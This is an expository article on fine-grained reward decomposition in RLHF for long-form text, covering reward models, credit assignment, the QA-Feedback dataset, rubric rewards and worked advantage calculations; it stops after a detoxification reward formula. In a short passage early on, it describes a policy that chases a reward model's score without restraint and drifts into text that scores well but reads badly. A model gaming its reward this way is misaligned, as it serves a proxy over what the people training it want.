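# Training language models on several fine-grained rewards instead of one: RLHF for long-form text

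## Why is one score per response a weak teaching signal for long text?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. In the standard form, each response receives one number for its overall quality, called a holistic reward, whether it is ten words long or three thousand. Fine-grained reward decomposition replaces that number with several. Each measures one kind of quality or error, such as factuality or relevance, and often applies to a single sentence or phrase. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) set out the approach and reported its founding experiments.

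### The standard pipeline

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score text. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the first model, now called the policy, towards responses that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT, the OpenAI recipe that became the template for ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

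The preferences usually take the form of pairwise comparisons. The model samples two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator says which is better. For many tasks people find this easier than giving a mark on an absolute scale. The reward model is typically a language model with one small extra layer, which reads the network's internal state at the end of the response and outputs a number $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. To learn from comparisons, it needs a rule that connects two scores to one choice. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, supplies it:

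$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose, $y_r$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. When the two scores are equal, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, not the annotator's reasons for the choice.

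In the third step the policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the policy. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, a policy that chases its score without restraint can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

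$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it began.

### Where the single score lands

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so reinforcement learning can treat a response as a sequence of choices. At step $t$ the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. In this notation Wu and colleagues write the holistic reward as

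$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the last step. A response of 3,000 tokens thus contains 2,999 zeros and one score. Many implementations also charge the KL penalty token by token, as *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) does in its account of the standard setup, but that term measures drift and carries no information about quality. The paper calls the resulting signal sparse and names the difficulty it creates, credit assignment: working out which of many choices earned the final result.

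The optimiser still has to do something with every token. What it uses is the advantage, a measure of how much better a choice turned out than one would have expected at that point:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the expected reward given the text so far, and $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected reward once the policy has added token $a_t$. The advantage, $Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$, makes the token more likely if positive and less likely if negative, in proportion to its size. Nobody knows $Q$ and $V$ exactly, so algorithms have to estimate the advantage, and the two most common ones do so in quite different ways.

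Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the value model, to predict $V$ at every token. Lambert illustrates the simplest version with a response that earns a final score of 0.73. Each token's advantage is that score minus the value model's prediction. The predictions are 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73, so the advantages shrink from 0.28 at the first position to 0 at the last. Since the final score is the same at every position, the advantages differ only because the predictions do, and the value model learned to make those predictions from final scores too.

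Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with the value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response $i$ is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO gives every token in the response this same $A_i$, so it doesn't distinguish between tokens. This removes the need for a value model, which saves a lot of memory. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives a second reason to omit the value model, which is that it is hard to train when typically only the last token has a reward.

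### Two problems that come with length

Suppose someone asks why leaves change colour in autumn and why some of them turn red. The policy answers:

> As the days shorten, trees stop replacing chlorophyll, the green pigment in their leaves. The leaves then produce the yellow pigments that show in October. Visitors travel a long way to see the display.

The first sentence is true. The second is false because the yellow pigments were in the leaf all summer, hidden by the green. The third is irrelevant. The answer also leaves out the red leaves.

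Suppose the reward model gives this answer a 1, and gives three other attempts at the question 1, 3 and 3. The group mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so under GRPO every token of the answer has an advantage of −1. The update makes the correct sentence about chlorophyll less likely, with the same weight as the false sentence and the one about visitors. PPO can in principle do better. Its usual estimator compares successive predictions of the value model, so if the value model could detect the falsehood, its prediction would drop as the false sentence appeared, which would lower the advantage of those tokens. But the value model would have to learn to do this from end-of-response scores. The omission is even harder to penalise, because it doesn't correspond to any token.

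A model can still learn from one score per response. Across many samples, some answers will contain the chlorophyll sentence without the false one, and they will tend to score higher, so the effects of the two sentences will slowly become distinguishable. But the signal is noisy. Lambert notes that estimates of the return vary more when rewards are sparse, and the longer the response, the more good and bad sentences share one score.

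The other problem arises earlier, when a person has to compare the responses. Suppose a rival answer explains the red pigment correctly, but says it twice and never mentions chlorophyll. Whether it is better depends on how much repetition is as bad as one falsehood, and on which omission matters more. Two annotators could spot every fault in both answers and still disagree. They may also miss some faults. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that an annotator comparing responses full of factual claims can easily miss a single false one and judge by writing style instead. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree, finds that they do so partly because errors are hard to detect and partly because people weigh the impact of errors differently. They also differ on how long they want an answer to be.

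Even screened experts often disagree when they compare responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, the two experts who rated the same pair on a five-point scale disagreed 50.1% of the time. That figure covers responses in general, so it is a baseline and does not measure the effect of length.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what an overall score captures. One group of crowdworkers rated summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked the same texts for ten types of error. A regression of the overall scores on the errors gave the most weight to refusals to answer, which are easy to spot, and much less to factual errors and misstatements of the source. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the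 texts and checked a subset for errors themselves. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, and did so by more when the text sounded assertive. A reward model trained on such scores would learn, at least in part, to reward confidence over accuracy. The difficulty of judging overall quality may also explain why the overall reward model of Wu and colleagues picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, against 70.9% for their model of completeness alone.

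Asking annotators for several scores instead of one does not guarantee that the scores are independent. As a check, Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some responses that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the instructions had told them to judge factuality regardless of the request. A bad overall impression can therefore affect the separate scores.

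Inconsistent scoring and credit assignment need separate remedies. Even if an annotator were perfectly consistent, a single score per response would not show which sentences earned it. Perfect credit assignment would not make the annotator more consistent, so the score divided among the sentences would still be unreliable.

### How accurate are reward models on long responses?

Most tests of reward models use responses of tens to hundreds of tokens. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses longer text, with preferred responses averaging about 3,200 tokens. It covers question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. In the first four parts, a reward model must rank one good response above three worse ones, which random guessing would do a quarter of the time. The reasoning part uses pairs of one correct and one incorrect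 solution.

The best of the more than 20 reward models tested were right about three times in four. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a small classifier that outputs a score directly, reached 74.9%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 reached 74.6% and 74.4% as judges, meaning language models prompted to assess other models' text. These averages combine very uneven results. The Skywork model scored 87.5% on question answering and 57.3% on retrieved documents, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.0% on question answering and 70.6% on retrieved documents.

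The judges' figures also come from the easier of two settings, in which the judge picks the best response from all the candidates at once. When the judges scored each response separately, GPT-4.1 fell to 53.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8%. Much of the drop comes from ties, which the benchmark counts as failures. Separate scoring is still closer to RLHF, where the optimiser requires a score for each response, and two tied responses to the same prompt receive the same advantage under GRPO.

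It is less clear how much of the error is due to length. In Huang and colleagues' own results table, the same three leading models score 74.9%, 72.3% and 76.5% on RewardBench 2, an earlier benchmark of general responses, which is almost exactly what they score here. This weakens the paper's conclusion that reward models do significantly worse on long text than on general text. The labels also need care because, outside the reasoning part, they come from language models. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the resulting preferences. (The published sizes of the five parts also sum to 1,584 examples, against a stated total of 1,816.) When a version of GPT-4o had to select the best response in one pass, it matched these labels in only 47% to 60% of cases, depending on the part. Gemini's filtering may account for some of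 that gap. A judge may also reach different verdicts when it works through a list of criteria than when it decides all at once. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the best score may have risen since.

A second experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about length. The researchers generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two copies of each. They inserted false or harmful statements into one copy, at a rate of one per thousand tokens, and harmless counterparts at the same places in the other. GPT-4o became less accurate as responses grew, even though the longer ones contained more errors to find, and it missed errors in the middle more often than those near the beginning or end. An older Skywork classifier remained accurate as length increased but detected errors best when they were near the end. Two models are a small sample, but for both of them the holistic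 score of a long answer depended partly on where its errors were.

### Finer by aspect, finer by density

Wu and colleagues use "fine-grained" in two senses at once. A reward can be finer by aspect, with separate scores for separate kinds of quality or error. It can also be finer by density, with rewards at more points in the text, such as after each sentence or each token. Either change is possible without the other, as the answer about autumn leaves shows.

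| | One overall judgement | Separate aspects |
|---|---|---|
| **One point in the text** | Standard RLHF: the whole answer scores 1 | Three scores at the end, for factuality, relevance and completeness |
| **Many points in the text** | *S2T-RLHF*: one overall score, divided among sentences and tokens | Wu and colleagues: the second sentence loses on factuality, the third on relevance, the whole answer on completeness |

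*S2T-RLHF* (2026) makes the reward denser but doesn't score separate aspects of quality. It multiplies the ordinary holistic score $R$ by a weight $\omega_s$ for each sentence $s$, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, then divides each sentence's share $\omega_s R$ among its tokens. The advantage of the whole response still determines whether the update raises or lowers the probability of its sentences. If the answer about leaves did worse than expected, the correct sentence about chlorophyll would become less likely along with the rest, though perhaps by a smaller amount.

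More frequent rewards help with credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a response raised or lowered its score. Scoring each aspect separately means annotators don't have to weigh a false statement against a digression. It can also capture omissions. If an answer ignores the red leaves it was asked about, a completeness score can reflect that, even if the score arrives only at the last token. Dividing an overall score among the sentences would miss it, because no sentence contains the omission.

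## How is human feedback turned into several reward models?

Training a policy on separate scores for relevance, factuality and completeness requires a way to produce those scores for every response it writes. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model per aspect, using feedback they collected for the purpose and released as the QA-Feedback dataset. The dataset is small, but it is a good example because the paper describes every step from an annotator's highlight to the reward the policy receives.

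### What the annotators marked

The questions come from ASQA, an earlier dataset of factual questions that are ambiguous and so need more than a one-line answer. One example is "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Robert Borden left office that year and Arthur Meighen succeeded him, so a good answer names both. Wu and colleagues supplied Wikipedia passages with each question, so the model had to find the answer in the text rather than remember it. ASQA's human-written answers average about 65 words. QA-Feedback has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

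The researchers used 1,000 training examples to teach T5-large, a fairly small language model, to answer in the right style. The model then wrote one answer to each of the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions. The researchers reviewed about 70 trial submissions and picked 15 crowdworkers, who marked the errors in these answers.

A worker highlighted each faulty stretch of text and assigned it one of five error types, which the researchers later merged into two aspects. The first, which this report calls relevance, groups irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent text, because a reader can spot these faults without consulting the passages. The second, factuality, covers statements that the passages contradict or fail to support. Missing information can't be highlighted in the answer, so for completeness the worker marked the sentences in the passages that the answer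 should have used. Finally, the worker rewrote the answer to fix all these problems.

Each highlighted span could have only one error type, and irrelevance took priority. If a span was irrelevant, the worker did not check whether it was true. In the answer about autumn leaves, a worker would mark the sentence about visitors as irrelevant without checking whether they do travel a long way to see the display. This rule saves effort and keeps one bad sentence from counting twice, but it also makes factual errors look rarer than they were. Factual errors account for 24% of the marked spans and relevance errors for 76%, but the irrelevant spans may also have contained false claims. Workers found 75% of the answers incomplete.

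Two workers annotated the same answer in 300 cases. They seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed much more often on whether a given stretch of text contained an error. They agreed on 83% of sub-sentences (the parts of a sentence between commas or semicolons) for relevance, 92% of sentences for factuality and 85% of whole answers for completeness. Wu and colleagues chose the segment for each reward model accordingly. Some of this agreement is due to chance. The 85% for completeness is still a good result, but two workers who each called 75% of answers incomplete at random would agree on 62.5% of them.

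The workers also saw the ASQA reference answer to each question while they worked. According to Wu and colleagues, its only purpose was to keep the comparison with models trained on those answers fair, and annotators should not need one in practice. But the instructions relied on it heavily. Background information counted as relevant only if the reference answer used it, and as missing only if both the reference answer and the passages contained it. Without the reference answer, workers would each have to decide what a curious reader would want to know, so they might well agree less often on relevance and completeness. Factuality judgments depended on it less, because the instructions told workers to check facts against the passages alone.

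### From annotations to reward models

All three reward models start from Longformer-base, a language model that processes long inputs and does not generate text. They differ in what input they take, what counts as a correct output and how they are trained.

The relevance model reads the question and the answer, with a separator token in front of each sub-sentence. At each separator it outputs the probability that the next sub-sentence contains an error. The correct label $g_j$ for sub-sentence $j$ is "has error" if any span that a worker marked for relevance overlaps it, and "no error" otherwise. Wu and colleagues discarded marked spans of fewer than five words, which they thought mostly reflected an annotator being very strict. Training then minimises an ordinary classification loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability:

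$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j} \log p(g_j \mid \text{question}, \text{answer})$$

Two commas split the first sentence about autumn leaves into three sub-sentences, and the whole answer has five. Only the last, about the visitors, is labeled "has error". After training, the model's predicted label for each sub-sentence becomes a reward of +1 for "no error" or −1 for "has error", regardless of the model's confidence.

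The factuality model works in much the same way, but it also takes the passages as input, and its separators stand before whole sentences. Training also skips any sentence that has a relevance error but no marked factual error, because under the annotation rule nobody checked whether such sentences were true. Labelling them "no error" would teach the model that irrelevant statements are accurate. The answer about leaves therefore provides one correct sentence, one false sentence and nothing from the third. This is a sensible way to treat missing labels, but when the policy trains, the factuality model has to score every sentence, including irrelevant ones, and it has had hardly any training on them.

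For completeness, Wu and colleagues switched to pairwise comparisons, citing earlier evidence that people judge whole texts more reliably by comparing them than by labelling errors. But no worker compared two answers for completeness. A program derived the comparisons from the corrected answers, as follows:

1. It matched each sub-sentence of the corrected answer to the passage sentence whose wording overlapped with it most. The matched sentences stand for the information that a complete answer should contain.
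2. The T5 model wrote four new answers to the question, and the program matched each of them to the passages in the same way.
3. The program scored each new answer by comparing its matched sentences with those of the corrected answer. In each pair, the answer with less missing information became the preferred one.

This gave 6,821 pairs. The completeness model takes the prompt and a whole answer, outputs one number, and learns from the pairs with the same loss as a holistic reward model. The matching works because the T5 model mostly copies from the passages, and text from a policy that paraphrased freely would be harder to match. The researchers checked 50 matches by hand and found more than 90% correct.

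The relevance and factuality models learn directly from the spans that people marked, while the completeness model learns from comparisons that a program made. Wu and colleagues also trained a holistic reward model as a baseline. They had the same workers compare pairs of answers by overall quality, which took about as long per question as marking the errors.

| Reward model | Text it scores | Where the labels come from | Training examples | Accuracy | Accuracy of a trivial guess |
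|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Sub-sentence | Marked spans | 15,438 sub-sentences | 69.6% | about 52% |
| Factuality | Sentence | Marked spans | 5,011 sentences | 77.8% | about 68% |
| Completeness | Whole answer | Pairs built from corrected answers | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% | 50% |
| Holistic | Whole answer | Pairs compared by people | 14,981 pairs | 57.2% | 50% |

### What the accuracy figures mean

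The last column of the table shows why the four models should not be ranked by accuracy. In the factuality training data, 3,411 of the 5,011 sentences have no error. If the development set has a similar mix, always answering "no error" would be right about 68% of the time, and the trained model improves on that by ten points. The relevance model is less accurate, but it improves on always guessing the more common label by about 17 points, because its two labels are almost evenly split.

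The completeness and holistic models look easier to compare, since both choose between two answers. The gap of almost 14 points may reflect the difficulty of judging overall quality, as Wu and colleagues believe. It may also reflect how the labels were made, because a program applied one rule to every completeness pair, while people, who are less consistent, made the holistic labels. A reward model could reach 70.9% by learning to detect overlap with the passages, whether or not readers would consider the overlapping answers complete.

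Wu and colleagues examined 20 sub-sentences on which the relevance model disagreed with the annotators, and all of them involved background information. The model rarely mistook a direct answer for irrelevant text. This pattern probably arose at least partly because annotators were told to judge background information by checking the reference answer, which the relevance model is not given. The factuality model tended to fail on sentences that rephrased the passages and did better on copied text. It caught more than 80% of the factual errors in direct answers, which contained more than 80% of all marked factual errors.

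These figures apply to answers from one T5 model. Wu and colleagues chose not to score ChatGPT's answers with their reward models, because a reward model trained on T5's mistakes may not detect another model's. It may also miss new kinds of mistakes that a policy makes as it improves.

### Other sources of aspect scores

Sparrow, a dialogue agent that DeepMind presented in 2022, used more than one reward model before Wu and colleagues did. One model predicted which reply people would prefer, and another predicted whether a reply broke a written rule. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, a month after the paper by Wu and colleagues, had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each trained on pairwise comparisons. This is a small change to the standard method, because annotators still compare two replies but answer a narrower question. In both systems, each score covered the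 whole reply, so it could show that a reply was unsafe but not which part.

Some aspects need no new annotation. In a second experiment, on reducing toxic text, Wu and colleagues used scores from Perspective, an existing classifier trained on millions of human ratings. A claim checker can score factuality by splitting a response into separate statements and looking for evidence for each one in a trusted source. People then decide which sources to trust instead of labelling each of the policy's answers. A few lines of code are enough to check requirements such as a word limit or a compulsory phrase. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract such requirements from each prompt and turn them into small programs before training began.

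### Rubric rewards

Much recent work takes aspect scores from a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and traces the idea to educational testing. It distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade a response on several dimensions such as accuracy and style, from atomic ones, which break quality down into yes-or-no questions. A judge checks the response against the criteria. The judge needs only instructions, so developers can add an aspect by writing a sentence, without collecting data to train another reward model.

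The formula in Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Rubrics as Rewards*, is typical. Prompt $x$ has $k$ criteria with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. The rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 when the weights are positive, so a prompt with twenty criteria doesn't produce larger rewards than a prompt with seven. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They gave criteria about common mistakes a weight of 0.9 and worded them positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

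A rubric for the question about autumn leaves might have two essential criteria, each with a weight of 1.0, that the answer explains the loss of chlorophyll and that it explains the red leaves. It might also have an important criterion with a weight of 0.7, that the answer says the yellow pigments were there all summer, and a criterion about avoiding irrelevant material with a weight of 0.9. The weights add up to 3.6. The answer meets only the chlorophyll criterion, so it scores 1.0/3.6, or 0.28. If it also explained the red leaves, it would score 0.56. The rubric lists the aspects separately and lowers the score for the missing explanation of red leaves, but the formula returns one number for the whole response, which doesn't show which sentence is false.

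Other versions allow partial credit. Weng and colleagues let the judge answer "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) let the judge award any share of a criterion's weight and show it a source document that the policy never sees. The judge can also read all the criteria together and return a single overall mark, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. Developers then don't have to choose numerical weights, but they no longer know how much each criterion counted. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives the judge one criterion at a time, which keeps a record of which criteria the response met.

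In a rubric reward, human feedback may be only indirectly connected to the policy's own answers. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. They then tested how much the reference mattered on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Policies scored 34.8% when trained with human-written rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics that a language model wrote without them. A model could thus write the criteria without visibly lowering the score, as long as it had a good answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using one fixed list of generic criteria for every prompt, such as "the response is concise", which did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

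Splitting the judgement can also make it less noisy. Suppose the judge makes an independent random error on each criterion, with variance $\tau^2$. Bhattarai and colleagues show that the error in the combined reward then has variance

$$\tau^2 \sum_{j} \left(\frac{w_j}{W}\right)^2$$

where $W$ is the total weight. For the four criteria about leaves this is roughly $\tau^2/4$. The calculation depends on the errors being independent, as the paper itself notes. A judge that is impressed by a confident tone may overrate the response on all four criteria, and averaging does nothing about that.

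### Is finer feedback always better?

The most direct challenge to fine-grained rewards comes from a study of image generation. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of reward model to predict people's overall satisfaction ratings for about 5,000 generated images. The coarse kind predicted the rating directly. The fine-grained kind first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the objects in the prompt, and then combined them with a linear formula. The coarse model made better predictions from the same number of images. It was also cheaper, assuming each extra attribute costs as much to label as an overall rating.

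In a second experiment, the researchers used a made-up rule to label images good or bad based on three attributes, so they knew which attributes mattered. A fine-grained model trained on those three beat the coarse one. Adding other attributes hardly helped, and performance collapsed when the model had only attributes the rule did not use.

The first result is weaker evidence against aspect reward models than it seems. AI models supplied all the attribute scores, so the fine-grained reward model may have failed because those scores were wrong. The test also measured how well each model predicted an overall rating, which favours a model trained only on that rating. Wu and colleagues wanted their reward models to detect particular errors, not to reconstruct an overall preference. The second experiment raises a more serious problem because it concerns the choice of aspects. If people care about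 something that no aspect covers, even accurate aspect reward models can steer the policy badly.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often GPT-4o chose the better of two answers in 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions. Without a rubric, GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 42.9%, worse than chance, when it used a rubric it had written from the question alone, but rose to 66.8% when it was shown sample answers before writing the rubric. On a larger set of human preferences, even rubrics based on sample answers did slightly worse than no rubric, at 64.7% against 67.1%.

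Shen and colleagues did better on both sets by refining the rubrics. Their method takes eight sample answers and splits any criterion that more than two of them satisfy, since it does little to distinguish between answers. It also discards criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, removes near-duplicates and gives less weight to correlated criteria. This raised GPT-4o's score to 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on the human preferences.

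A rubric written from the prompt alone can still work. Weng and colleagues used GPT-5 to write theirs this way, and their reward raised the accuracy of a Qwen3.5 judge on RewardBench 2 from 80.0% to 85.1%. They used a stronger model to write the criteria than Shen and colleagues did, and their reward also includes the code checks. It adds a separate score for the response as a whole, because criteria judged one by one can miss how the parts of a response work together.

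More criteria don't always add much information either. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a study of multimodal generation, going from one criterion to five improved the judge's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, although going from five to twenty added another 4.2. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open family of models, a judge rated about 6.2 million responses on four aspects, with a separate request for each. The correlations between the aspects ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, so the four scores carried nearly the same information. Some of this correlation may be real, since a weak model's responses tend to be bad in several ways at once. But a general impression of each response may also have influenced all the judge's ratings, as it did for the human annotators in Hosking and colleagues' study. QA-Feedback is partly protected against this because each marked span counts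 against only one aspect.

The best evidence in favour of finer feedback on text comes from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). To find out which attributes matter, the researchers had three annotators mark what they liked and disliked in 100 responses and explain why in their own words. They sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then marked spans in 277 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ticked the reasons that applied. The same model rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, and the policy learned from the pair of responses before and after each edit.

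Human judges preferred the resulting policy to one trained on ordinary comparisons of whole responses, with Elo scores of 1634 and 1465 respectively. Part of that advantage could come from having more training pairs (1,303 against 277), but a version trained on only the original and final rewrite of each response, also 277 pairs, still scored 1612. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 40 test prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between 1634 and 1465 runs from 4 to 247 points. The rewrites may also have helped by giving the policy better text to learn from than it would usually have produced itself.

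CH-Wang and colleagues didn't train aspect reward models, and their annotations would be hard to use for that. Their annotators agreed moderately well on which of two responses was better, but hardly at all on exact spans and reasons. The researchers argue this isn't real disagreement, because nobody asked the annotators to mark every fault, and they might well accept each other's marks. Such annotations are good enough for rewriting, since each mark leads to an edit even if no one else made it. But a reward model of the kind trained on QA-Feedback also learns from unmarked text, which counts as free of errors, so every fault left unmarked becomes a wrong label.

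## Where in the text is each reward placed?

The three reward models trained on QA-Feedback score sub-sentences, sentences and whole answers, but PPO needs one reward for each token. Wu and colleagues bridge the gap by placing each score on the last token of the segment it describes, so that token $t$ receives

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

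The symbols mean the following:

- $K$ is the number of aspect reward models, here three, and $L_k$ is the number of segments in the response at the density of aspect $k$.
- $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $T_j^k$ is the position of that segment's last token, and $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else.
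- $w_k$ is the weight of the aspect. Wu and colleagues settled on 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.
- $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the token, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, as before.

Most tokens don't end a segment, so they receive only the KL term. With $\beta = 0.3$, the value chosen for question answering, this term is $-0.3 \times \ln 2$, or about −0.21, for a token that the policy has made twice as likely as it was at the start, and about +0.21 for a token that has become half as likely. The last token of a sentence also receives both a relevance score and a factuality score, and the last token of the answer receives the completeness score as well.

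The policy writes the whole answer before the reward models score it. The training program then places each score at the end of its segment, because a segment can't be judged until it is complete. The same formula works for segments of any size, including whole sections of a long document.

### A worked example

Wu and colleagues illustrate the formula with a question about whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. The answer has two sentences. It begins by claiming that water takes longer to boil there, which the factuality model marks as false, and then says correctly that the boiling point is lower. Both sentences are relevant, and neither contains a comma, so each is a single sub-sentence. Suppose the completeness model gives the answer +1. Leaving out the KL penalty, the rewards are

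$$\text{end of the false sentence:}\quad 0.3(+1) + 0.5(-1) = -0.2$$

$$\text{end of the true sentence:}\quad 0.3(+1) + 0.5(+1) + 0.3(+1) = +1.1$$

A single terminal reward with the same total would be 0.9. PPO turns either set of rewards into advantages with a formula known as generalized advantage estimation:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\,\big(r_{t'} + \gamma V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})\big)$$

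Here $V$ is the value model's prediction, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how quickly a reward's contribution shrinks with its distance from the token. If every value estimate is zero, a token's advantage is the sum of the rewards at or after it, each reduced according to its distance. The table uses $\gamma = 1$ and sentences of 20 tokens.

| Rewards | $\lambda$ | Advantages in the false sentence | Advantages in the true sentence |
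|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 and +1.1 at the sentence ends | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 at the end of the answer | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| −0.2 and +1.1 at the sentence ends | 0.95 | 0.07 to 0.19 | 0.42 to 1.1 |
| 0.9 at the end of the answer | 0.99 | 0.61 to 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.9 |

In the top two rows, where rewards do not fade, the false sentence has an advantage of 0.9 under both schemes, because its tokens get credit for everything that follows, including the true sentence. Only the true sentence benefits from the denser rewards.

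Placement matters more when a reward's effect fades with distance. In both tasks that Wu and colleagues studied, a per-token factor of 0.95 worked best for fine-grained rewards and 0.99 worked best for holistic ones. A reward 50 tokens away counts for 8% of its size at 0.95 and 61% at 0.99. A single reward at the end has to affect tokens throughout the answer, so it needs the slower fading. Even at 0.95, the false sentence still has a positive advantage. The advantage at the end of that sentence would be negative only if the true sentence were at least 34 tokens long.

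A negative advantage normally results from subtracting the value model's prediction from the return. Suppose the model has learned to predict the rewards for two relevant, true sentences and a complete answer. With $\lambda = 1$ and rewards at the sentence ends, it predicts 1.9 at the start and 1.1 after the false sentence, because that sentence's reward has already been given. The tokens of the false sentence then have an advantage of $0.9 - 1.9 = -1.0$, and those of the true sentence have $1.1 - 1.1 = 0$. With one terminal reward, a value model that did not detect the falsehood would still predict 1.9 throughout, and every token in both sentences would have an advantage of −1.0.

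A perfect value model would lower its prediction to 0.9 at the falsehood, which would give the same advantages as the denser rewards. Moving the rewards therefore does not change what the policy should ideally learn, as long as their total stays the same, but the value model no longer has to detect the errors itself.

The formula adds up the scores without dividing by the number of segments, so punctuation affects the total. The opening sentence about autumn leaves has two commas, which give it three relevance rewards of 0.3 and one factuality reward of 0.5, for a total of 1.4. The same content without commas would earn 0.8. Adding one comma to a false but relevant sentence raises its total from −0.2 to +0.1.

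### The same reward in a different place

In their detoxification experiment, Wu and colleagues had only one aspect, so the question was purely one of density. Perspective, the toxicity classifier, gives any text a score from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). The holistic reward is 1 minus the score of the whole output. For the sentence-level reward, let $p_j$ be the toxicity of the first $j$ sentences together. Sentence $j$ then earns the drop in toxicity that it causes:

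$$R_j = p_{j-1} - p_j$$

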